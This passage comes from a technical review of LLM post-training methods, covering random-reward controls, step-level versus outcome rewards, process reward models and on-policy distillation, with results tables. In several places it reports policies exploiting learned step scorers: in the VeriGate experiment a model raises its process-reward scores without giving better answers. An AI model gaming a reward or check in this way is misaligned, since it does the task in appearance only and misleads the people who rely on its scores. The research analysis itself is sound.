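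These explanations can't cover every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems and trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on them for 500 steps each. At the checkpoint from the end of the main stage of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. At a checkpoint from shortly afterwards, when pretraining had moved to more selective data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, though four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

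Mao and colleagues prove that rewards drawn independently of the answers carry no information about which answers are correct. The calculation for failed attempts also gives an average update of zero for such rewards, apart from the effects of clipping. But individual runs still drift, some apparently towards skills the model already had but seldom used. The gains depend heavily on the starting model. Two neighbouring checkpoints trained on the same answers and random rewards. The later one gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which model had written the answers, while the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9.

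The cause remains disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some experiments found no consistent benefit from random rewards, and in Chaudhry's test random rewards lowered greedy accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%. A comparison of interfaces should therefore include a random-reward control, so that an improvement any reward would have produced isn't credited to a particular interface.

A control that rewards only format is just as useful. In Chaudhry's experiment, rewarding any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy per sampled attempt from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any version of RFT did. RFT's gain on that measure may therefore have come from formatting alone. Testing more than one family of models on problems newer than the models also helps. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

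## When is feedback on individual steps worth its cost?

The verdict on a final answer doesn't show which steps made it right or wrong. Working that out from results is called the credit-assignment problem. In the school problem, the answer 133 is wrong only because of the addition at step three, but GRPO lowers the probability of all ten lines. Over many attempts this can average out, because the good lines also appear in successful solutions and the bad sum rarely does. Step labels replace this slow averaging with a direct judgement of each step. Whether they are worth collecting depends on how slow the averaging is and how reliable the labels are.

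### Where step labels come from

People can read a solution and mark the mistakes. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a reference solution and asked them to mark the first step that was false or had to be undone to reach a correct solution. They discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They saved effort by showing people wrong solutions that their current process reward model rated highly, since the model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. When a large model replaced the human labellers, choosing solutions in roughly this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

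If a program can check the final answer, sampling can replace people in labelling steps. Methods such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, which *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) lists among the cheaper extensions of human labelling, score each step by whether continuations sampled from it reach the correct answer. This takes a lot of computation. With 32 continuations after each of the first nine steps of a ten-step solution, labelling one solution takes as much computation as writing 144 new ones. A wrong step can also score well, because a correct continuation may still exist after it, as Fan, Cong and colleagues point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For example, if the model writes 144 + 180 = 314 but often notices the mistake and corrects it, the faulty step will get a fairly good score.

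A formal proof checker gives the most reliable labels because it tests every inference, but the work has to be written in a formal language. The remaining option is a model trained to check steps, using labels from one of these sources or a stronger model's judgements. Running it on new attempts takes little compute, but it makes mistakes that the model being fine-tuned can learn to exploit.

### Early evidence

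Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
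|---|---|---|---|
| Copying its own solutions that reached the right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then training on outcome reward model's choices | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
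| Human solutions, then training on process reward model's choices | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The well-known result that both kinds of feedback gave similar final answers but different reasoning comes from the top two rows. However, the "process-based" method in that comparison is ordinary imitation of human solutions, with no step marks. The rows that use step marks differ little from their outcome-based counterparts. Raters also disagreed so much that the error rates of 4.4% and 3.5% could each be anything from below 1% to above 6%.

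The difference is small partly because the outcome reward model had learned to judge individual steps. It was trained only on whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions matched the human step labels better than they matched those outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset. A mistake in a short arithmetic problem usually makes the answer wrong, so learning to detect mistakes helps a model predict failure. The process reward model also depended on outcome labels, because its training started from the outcome reward model's weights.

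Lightman and colleagues found a much larger advantage on the harder MATH problems. Their process reward model, built on GPT-4, scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. The highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and the model's lead over an outcome reward model grew with the number of solutions available. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model selected a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

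The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues added a controlled test with smaller ones. A large process reward model labelled the same sets of solutions in two ways, step by step and with a single verdict on each solution. A third set of labels came from checking final answers. The models trained on step labels were the best at selecting solutions at every dataset size. Those trained on the large model's single verdicts also did better than those trained on answer checks, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

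These experiments tested how well scorers select among solutions. The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same throughout, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning. A scorer that selects well can still be a poor training signal, because the policy can drift towards answers that the scorer rates too highly. Training also requires determining which tokens to change, and a ranking of whole solutions doesn't provide that information.

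### When outcomes can replace step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much a learner loses if a fixed dataset of attempts records only the total reward $R$ of each attempt $\tau$ and not the reward of each step. Their method fits a step reward whose sums match the recorded totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

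Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use $\hat r$. It may credit the wrong steps, since many ways of splitting a total fit equally well, but that does no harm if it predicts correctly how much reward other policies would earn. With $n$ attempts of length $H$ and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the prediction error for a policy $\pi$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most proportional to

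$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_h,a)}$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how much more often some action in some state occurs under $\pi$ than in the data. Learning from step rewards needs the same kind of coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step supervision, up to factors polynomial in the length.

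A small case shows why totals can be enough. Suppose two openings, $A$ and $A'$, lead to the same state, and two endings, $B$ and $B'$, are possible from there. Then

$$R(A'B') = R(A'B) + R(AB') - R(AB)$$

so three recorded totals determine the reward of an attempt that nobody made. The data have to cover every step, but not every combination of steps. In a ten-step task with two choices per step, where earlier choices don't affect the state, random data include each choice half the time and $C$ is 2. A particular sequence of ten choices appears only once in 1,024 attempts.

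This argument applies only when different openings can lead to the same state. In a language model, the state is normally the entire text so far, so different openings never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then becomes the ratio for whole answers, which can grow exponentially with length. The theorem is more useful if we can group texts by meaning, for instance by treating every solution that has established a total of 324 items as the same state.

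Polynomial factors can also make training expensive. The bound allows the number of attempts to grow with $H^3$, though the number actually needed may be lower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) derives a gap between outcome and process supervision that grows as $n/\log n$ for chains of $n$ steps if no step is redundant. For 100 steps, that is a factor of about 20, ignoring constants. Such a gap is consistent with a theorem that neglects polynomial factors, but a developer might gladly pay for step labels to avoid it.

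### Turning outcomes into step rewards

If a learner can sample continuations and check their answers, it can make its own step rewards. Let $V^\mu(s)$ be the probability that some policy $\mu$ succeeds from state $s$. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to that probability:

$$A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)$$

For the last step, the first term is the actual result. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of solving the school problem at the start, 70% after the two multiplications, and 5% after writing 314. The last figure is above zero because the model occasionally catches the error. The two correct multiplications then get a combined +0.10, and the faulty addition gets −0.65.

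Summing the advantages over a whole attempt cancels the intermediate probabilities and leaves $R - V^\mu(s_1)$. Because $V^\mu(s_1)$ is the same for every attempt at the problem, a policy that maximises total advantage also maximises the outcome. Jia and colleagues prove this for any $\mu$, including a weak one, and show that small errors in the estimated advantages cause only limited harm if the estimates cover the relevant states.

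The success probability does not have this property. Used as a reward, it rewards the model at every step for being in a promising position, whether or not the step improved anything. Jia and colleagues construct a task where the policy that maximises this reward scores below the best policy by at least a third of the full reward scale. Scores from sampled continuations, as in Math-Shepherd, estimate this success probability, so they have the same problem. Subtracting the previous state's score from the current one fixes it.

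### How later steps hide an early mistake

Outcomes become much less informative about early steps as solutions get longer. Suppose 100 steps remain after the current one, each is correct 95% of the time, and any error spoils the answer. An attempt will then succeed 0.6% of the time if the current step is correct and never if it is wrong. If we make 100 attempts from a correct step and 100 from a wrong one, all of them will more likely than not fail, and we won't be able to tell which step was better. With seven steps left, the success rates are 70% and zero, so a few attempts are enough to tell.

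Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a general lower bound. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the states are just after a good and a bad version of step $t$, and suppose that each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of that difference. When the remaining difference is small, telling the two versions apart from outcomes with total error probability $\epsilon$ takes at least

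$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

attempts. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is 32. Doubling the number of outcomes at $\eta = 0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps. Sampling more answers to the same prompt helps even less if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of answers is worth at most ten independent ones.

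Emadi's bound and Jia and colleagues' theorem can both hold, as the example above shows. A policy that never makes a mistake is still in a correct state after 100 steps, while only 0.6% of the attempts in the data are. The coverage coefficient $C$ is therefore at least 170, and for 1,000 steps it is about $10^{22}$. Jia and colleagues' theorem keeps $C$ as a separate factor, and the exponential growth in Emadi's bound appears there. For this reason, Emadi also places the setting of the lower bound outside theirs. The exponential growth in Emadi's bound disappears if later steps do not blur the difference ($\eta = 1$).

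Emadi asks whether one can judge a particular step, while Jia and colleagues ask whether one can find a good policy, which may not require knowing where each fault lies. Their comparison also uses a fixed dataset. When its coverage is poor, adding step rewards doesn't guarantee success either, because the data still lack the good behaviour.

Step rewards have a stronger advantage when the learner can use them to collect better data. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. It then gets the whole solution right once in ten billion attempts. If it is told after each step whether that step is correct, and keeps the correct steps, it needs about 100 tries at individual steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for learners that explore, a class of problems exists that is easy with step rewards but not with outcomes alone. *Post-Training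 with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that step rewards require a base model that predicts the next token reasonably well, but it does not also need to produce the whole answer sometimes. Step rewards can therefore train a model to do things the base model could not. Judged by whole answers, that would count as support expansion, although Zhao and colleagues class step feedback as reshaping.

### Step rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

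Even perfectly accurate step labels can teach a model the wrong thing if training adds them up badly. For example, a problem might have two solution methods, a short one with three steps and a padded one with ten, most of which restate the question. In both, only the last step can go wrong.

| | Short method | Padded method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the last step is right | 90% | 70% |
| Average number of correct steps | 2.9 | 9.7 |
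| Average share of steps that are correct | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Chance that every step is correct | 90% | 70% |

Rewarding each correct step strongly favours the padded method. Dividing the reward by the number of steps removes most of this distortion but still ranks the padded method higher. Scoring by the probability that every step is correct, or by the total advantage, ranks the methods correctly.

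Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state the general condition. At every history $h$, meaning everything that has happened so far, the actions that maximise total step reward must all be among those that maximise the expected outcome:

$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{step}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{outcome}}(h)$$

Step rewards can be completely different from the outcome as long as their totals lead to the same choices. Potential shaping, which adds an amount on entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, always meets this condition.

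Wu and colleagues tested this on a task where an agent has to identify a hidden value and can pay for clues from various tools before it answers. The task is small enough to compute the best policy exactly. Agents trained on outcomes behaved much like that policy, while agents rewarded only for the immediate progress from each clue chose tools as if no further clues would follow. They then gave each action partial credit for later progress, multiplying the credit by $\gamma$ for each step of delay. As $\gamma$ rose from 0 to 1, the agents switched to the better policy between 0.5 and 0.7. On the test histories, violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95, and performance then levelled off. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards when the tools were described in words. However, the tasks were small, and the progress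 scores came from a hand-written rule, not a learned model.

Later scores helped here, whereas summing step marks in the school problem could reward the faulty addition. This is because progress scores can be negative and their total reflects how far the attempt got, while marks for correct lines keep accumulating after a fatal mistake.

A score for the chance that every step is correct avoids this, but it gives little signal early in training, when long solutions almost always contain errors. Emadi suggests starting with a sum, which is easier to learn from, and moving to the all-correct score as the model improves.

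### Comparisons inside reinforcement learning

Few experiments train a policy and vary only the step reward. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K using GRPO with five answers per prompt. Their step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. They measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems and had the reasoning judged on 45 of them.

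| Weight on step reward | Weight on final answer | Accuracy | Logically valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards raised accuracy by ten points, but the reasoning got worse, contrary to the paper's abstract. The model trained only on step rewards wrote the longest solutions relative to the references and often contradicted itself. Adding a small weight on the final answer fixed much of this with little loss of accuracy. This is almost the reverse of Uesato and colleagues' main result, probably because a model can match a reference calculation without reasoning soundly.

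The gain in accuracy can't be attributed to the form of feedback alone either, because the step reward used full reference solutions while the outcome reward used only their last line. The step reward therefore partly rewarded imitation, and a solution by a different valid method would have scored poorly. Each setting has only one reported result, so chance may explain why the 10% mixture did worse than no step reward at all.

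A more cautious design uses step scores only when the verifier rejects every sampled answer and so provides no training signal. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got every sampled answer wrong on 40% of MATH prompts and 78% of prompts from a harder set, even after a full pass of GRPO training. On such prompts, their method uses scores from a process reward model instead. Each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, compared with the group average. If some answers pass, the method uses ordinary GRPO.

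The averages below, over six mathematics benchmarks, are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Verifier only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, no verifier | 10.0% |
| Separate step scores, no verifier | 21.7% |
| Verifier, with product of step scores when all answers fail | 26.7% |
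| Verifier, with separate step scores when all answers fail | 27.8% |

Training on the product of the step scores alone failed badly, although Lightman and colleagues had used the same kind of product very successfully for selecting answers. The policy learned to raise its step scores without improving its answers. A different process reward model gave this policy an average score of 0.03, while the one used in training gave it 0.51. With the gate, the averages were 0.14 and 0.20 respectively. The verifier scored both policies at about 0.02 in that test, so the gate reduced the exploitation but didn't produce more correct answers there.

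Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, but average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC, and Dr. GRPO achieved over half as much without any step scores. The experiment is good evidence for giving the verifier priority over step scores, but weaker evidence that step scores are worth adding.

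### Learning to check steps without step labels

Fan and colleagues developed the idea that had appeared by accident in Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model. Their method, TIPS, trains a language model to judge other models' solutions. The judge reasons about a solution, labels each step, and then gives a verdict on whether the answer is right. The reward depends only on that verdict. If careful checking leads to better verdicts, reinforcement learning should train the judge to check more carefully.

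TIPS trained judges with 4 billion parameters on just 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the better judge's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A published 7-billion-parameter model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, though it came from an older base model and did not write out its reasoning. In a fairer comparison, another 4-billion-parameter model trained on step labels from sampled continuations scored 61.7, while TIPS scored 77.7 from the same starting model. Without written reasoning, TIPS improved step checking by less than one point.

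Fan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning $Z$ reveals about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y\mid S) \;\ge\; H(D\mid S) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,S)$$

Here $D$ is the true verdict, $S$ is what the judge has extracted from the solution before reasoning, $P_e$ is the judge's error rate, and $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. If both verdicts are equally likely at first, the judge errs 10% of the time and the step labels determine the verdict, the bound is 0.53 bits. A judge could meet the bound by knowing only that some step is wrong, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the judge can find that step, and the evidence that it can comes from the benchmark results.

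The method fails when the outcome of an attempt doesn't reflect the quality of its steps. An agent that uses tools, for example, may fail because of something it never did, and the gains for such agents were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. One older model's verdicts kept improving while its step labels got worse, which suggests that it had found a shortcut.

Better fault-finding also did little to improve selection. The new judge scored 25 points higher on ProcessBench, but accuracy when choosing among eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Fan and colleagues did not train a policy with the new judge, so its value for training is unknown.

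### When to pay for step feedback

Step feedback adds little when problems are short, a reliable verifier exists and most groups of attempts contain both right and wrong answers. Outcomes then already provide a usable signal, and the model might exploit a learned step scorer. Extra attempts would be a better use of the budget.

The case for step feedback is much stronger for long tasks where the model almost never completes a whole attempt correctly but often gets individual steps right. Measuring the error rate at each step, or the success rate when the model continues from a correct partial attempt, can identify such tasks. If the model can't do even the individual steps, it needs demonstrations or hints instead.

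Labeling every step may not be necessary. Emadi shows that if all steps blur the signal equally, evenly spaced checks protect best against the worst case. In a 100-step solution where each step preserves a fraction $\eta = 0.9$ of the signal, a check every 20 steps preserves at least 12% of the signal about any step, whereas the final answer alone preserves 0.003% of the signal about the earliest steps. When answers can be checked, sampling continuations is a reasonable way to get these step labels. A stronger model's token predictions may be another source.

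Step labels are also worthwhile when the reasoning itself has to be right, as in teaching. The labels should then reflect whether each step is sound, not whether it matches a reference. However, rewarding written steps can change what a model writes. When no program can check the answer, step labels may take almost no extra work because, as Lightman and colleagues note, a person deciding whether the solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway.

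A learned step scorer needs testing on the problems where training will rely on it. Agrawal and colleagues found that their scorer separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on MATH-500 but gave low scores to many correct solutions on harder sets. On those harder problems, every answer tends to fail and training depends on the step scores, so a few hundred human labels there are more useful for testing the scorer than a good average on an easier benchmark.

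## When should a teacher's predictions replace or supplement a reward?

With only a reward, a student model has to find good behaviour by trial and error. If another model already has that behaviour, its next-token predictions can supply corrections directly, without a verifier or step labels. On-policy distillation, which applies those predictions to the student's own rollouts, often takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. But it works best when the student can already nearly produce the teacher's behaviour, and the teachers that best meet this condition have usually been trained with reinforcement learning.

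### One update, step by step

Thinking Machines builds the method on an ordinary reinforcement learning program. The student writes an answer, and the program records the probability the student gave each sampled token. The teacher then computes its own probabilities for the same tokens in a single pass, because it doesn't have to generate any text. Each token's advantage $A_t$ is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.

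A policy-gradient step then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Many reinforcement learning programs already penalise distance from a reference model, so replacing that model with the teacher can take just one line of code.

In the school problem, suppose that after "144 + 180 =" the student gives 324 a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.95. A rollout that continues with 324 gets an advantage of about +1.2 at that token, and one that continues with 314 gets about −4.0, as before. Because the calculation doesn't use anything that comes later, the student doesn't have to finish its answer, and training can use short rollouts. Thinking Machines tried including later gaps and found no benefit.

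This also means that the penalty falls on the tokens where the student goes wrong rather than on the errors that follow from them. In one example, a small Qwen student solved a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's largest penalties fell on tokens that began misleading phrases. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

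*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) distinguishes three ways to compare the teacher's predictions with the student's: over the whole vocabulary, over the few tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability, or only at the token the student sampled. The last method is the most common because it needs the least computation and memory. It gives the right update on average, but each sample shows only whether one token was a good choice.

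### Why the two models need to overlap

If the student gives 324 a probability of 0.001, it will write that number about once in a thousand visits to this point. In the other rollouts, the update can only make 314 less likely. Comparing whole vocabularies removes the element of luck but not the underlying problem. Let $p_a$ and $q_a$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $a$. Gradient descent on the divergence changes the token's raw score in proportion to

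$$p_a\left(\log\frac{q_a}{p_a} + D_{\text{KL}}\right)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence at that position. Say the student gives 324 a probability of 0.001 and 314 the rest, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The push towards 324 is then about 0.01. Copying a teacher's answer that contains 324 would give a push of 0.999, a hundred times as large. Thinking Machines therefore trains its students on example answers first, to make new tokens possible, and uses distillation afterwards to choose among them.

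The student can also end up with less variety than the teacher. Suppose the teacher uses two correct methods equally often and a third method once in a thousand attempts. A student that always uses the first method has a divergence of 0.69 at that choice, while a student that uses all three equally often has a divergence of 1.67. *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes this as mode-seeking, meaning that the loss penalises the student much more for doing what the teacher would avoid than for leaving out some of what the teacher would do.

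A strong model can be a poor teacher. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of models over 200 updates.

| Student | Teacher | Gain in accuracy | Share of the gap to the teacher closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code | The same model after reinforcement learning | 7.7 points | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 0.8 points | 13% |
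| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 22.8 points | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B | 2.1 points | 14% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | The same model after reinforcement learning | 12.0 points | 71% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | Skywork-7B | 6.3 points | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | R1-Distill-7B | 2.8 points | 16% |

Skywork-7B started about 31 points ahead of its student. A version of the student trained with reinforcement learning was only about 17 points ahead, but as a teacher it brought almost twice the gain. Size isn't always an obstacle, since the largest gain in the table came from a teacher larger than its student. But with every larger teacher, the loss stopped falling early, while teacher and student still disagreed a good deal.

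The researchers couldn't establish why the gradients weakened while much of the disagreement remained. Copying the teacher's answers first had rescued failing runs in earlier work but did not help here. Two students ended at 40.2% and 22.6% with this step, and at 42.7% and 22.7% without it. It's worth checking in a short run that the loss keeps falling before relying on a larger teacher.

### The Qwen3 comparison and the cost it leaves out

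The best-known case for replacing a reward comes from Qwen3's developers. They took a model that had already learned from a teacher's answers and trained it further in two ways, according to their technical report as quoted by Thinking Machines.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
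| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference in score on it is about two problems. The tenfold difference in compute is more striking.

In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines trained the base model Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 example solutions, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised this to 70% in about 150 steps. The company extended the trend from the first stage and estimated that training on solutions alone would take about two million of them to reach 70%. By this estimate, distillation takes about a ninth of the computation if the solutions already exist, and about a thirtieth if a teacher has to write them. The comparison with reinforcement learning is rougher, because it relies on the Qwen3 figures and on an assumption that 17,920 GPU hours is roughly what training on two million solutions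 would take.

These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the student. A developer without a finished version would first have to make one. If that took 17,920 GPU hours and the teacher had only one student, the total would be 19,720 GPU hours, 10% more than training the student directly by reinforcement learning. With ten students, the average would fall to about 3,600 GPU hours per student. Distillation saves the most compute when someone else has already trained the teacher or when many students can share it.

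Training on a teacher's predictions can also work with very few prompts. Thinking Machines trained a student on a single maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. Repeated reinforcement learning on one problem often just teaches the model the answer. A teacher's predictions cover the whole solution, so the student can learn more from each repetition.

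A teacher can be an earlier version of the student, which is useful when training has damaged an old skill. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on general chat prompts, without having to rebuild the reward that had originally taught the model to follow instructions. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

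### Is a denser signal better?

The usual explanation for these savings, that a teacher corrects every token while a reward gives one number per answer, seems incomplete. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-OPD*, got better results by ignoring some of the corrections when training a 0.6-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. After the same number of updates, training on a random 80% of tokens gave 38.4% on MATH-500, compared with 30.2% for training on all of them. Every share from 40% to 90% did better than the full set.

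The researchers suggest that a small student can't absorb so many noisy corrections. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% with 30% of the tokens and 71.2% with all of them, a much smaller effect. However, a random subset of tokens gives the same update on average, apart from its scale and some extra noise, so the gain can't come from leaving out bad corrections in particular. It may have more to do with how the optimiser responds to noise.

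Choosing tokens deliberately should make more difference. However, many of the tokens with the largest log-probability gaps are improbable under both models. The gap is the same whether the student and teacher give a token probabilities of 0.08 and 0.8 or 0.0001 and 0.001, but the token is likely under the teacher only in the first case. When the researchers kept the 10% of tokens with the largest gaps, about a fifth of them had probabilities of at most 1% under both models, and these accounted for half of the total size of the advantages. Replacing these improbable tokens with others raised accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%.

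*DIAL-OPD* turns this into a score that combines the advantage with the difference in probability:

$$s_t = |A_t|^{1-\beta}\;|\pi_T(y_t) - \pi_\theta(y_t)|^{\beta}$$

The score uses only the log-probability gap at $\beta = 0$ and only the plain difference at $\beta = 1$. Training on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores beat standard full-token training by up to 5.25 points on average across seven maths benchmarks. Its lead over the best full-token variant, which had other corrections for noise, was at most 1.24 points.

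Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an even more extreme test in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, training on one or two tokens per rollout. The table gives average accuracy on three maths competitions for two of their nine pairs of models.

| Tokens used from each rollout | 1.7B student, 30B teacher | 4B student, same model after GRPO as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.7% | 6.1% |
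| All | 27.5% | 16.1% |
| One at random | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| The one with the most negative advantage | 26.8% | 14.3% |
| The one with the most positive advantage | 29.0% | 16.4% |
| Both of those | 28.9% | 15.4% |
| Teacher's own score | 59.0% | 15.8% |

Training on a single random token recovered 37% of the full gain in the first pair and 47% in the second. That is a lot for one token in several thousand, but it also shows that the other tokens contribute something. The best choices of token did about as well as full training. However, the teacher still has to score every token to find the most extreme one, and the method then discards most of those scores before the update. It also saves little computation, because generating the rollouts takes up most of the computation.

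Liu and colleagues report that in each of nine pairs, at least one sparse method matched or beat full training. They tried several methods on each pair, and picking the best afterwards makes sparse training look somewhat better than it is. Their measurements of disagreement with the teacher are harder to attribute to this selection. In the second pair, full training reduced the divergence from the teacher from 0.441 to 0.005, while training on the most positive token left it at 0.428. Both students scored about 16%. A student can evidently gain most of the teacher's accuracy without learning to write like the teacher, so the number of bits in the teacher's predictions is a poor guide to how much the student will improve.

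### A teacher made from the student itself

Developers who don't have a stronger model can use a copy of the student as the teacher and give it information that the student lacks. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used reference solutions. The student gets only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model whose prompt also contains the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher predicts each next token of the student's attempt, without writing a solution itself, and the student learns to match those predictions.

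In the school problem, the copy's prompt would include a solution containing 324, so the copy should assign a high probability to that number after "144 + 180 =". Its predictions provide a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO provides none. They also give credit to a correct step worded differently from the reference, provided the copy can relate the two.

The researchers compared this with GRPO and with SFT, averaging over four sets of competition problems.

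| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 48.3% | 28.8% |
| SFT on the reference solutions | 50.0% | 49.6% | 28.0% |
| GRPO on the final answers | 51.3% | 49.6% | 30.5% |
| Self-distillation with the reference solutions | 52.2% | 50.4% | 30.0% |

The comparison with SFT is the most useful for judging the interface, because both methods had the same reference solutions. Self-distillation used them to correct the student's own attempts, and at every model size it scored 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than SFT, which trained the student to copy them. GRPO had only the final answers, so its results also reflect a difference in information. Self-distillation matched GRPO while generating roughly 8 to 12 times fewer tokens, largely because it sampled one short attempt per problem where GRPO sampled eight long ones.

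The differences are small, and each method's reported score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems. The teacher's prompt accidentally used a different chat format from the student's, so some of what the student learned may be about format. At 1.7 billion parameters, the method did slightly worse than GRPO and lowered the score on one of the four benchmarks. The researchers think a model that small can't make good use of a solution even when it has one. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, comparing predictions across the whole vocabulary scored about two points higher on one benchmark and three points higher on another than comparing only the sampled tokens.

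Giving the teacher the answer is risky because its predictions may depend on information that can't be worked out from the problem. In that case, the student can only learn to guess.

### Written criticism and error messages

The extra information can also be about the attempt itself, such as a failed program's error message or a judge's written critique. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress such feedback, from whole critiques to a single number. For the failed school problem, a verifier returns 0, while a critique might point out that 144 + 180 is 324, which shows where the error is, what kind it is and how to correct it.

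The simplest way to use a critique is to put it in the teacher's prompt and distil as before. SDPO (Hübotter et al., 2026) does this with a copy of the student as the teacher. The judge that writes the critique only has to produce text, so it can be a commercial model whose token probabilities aren't available.

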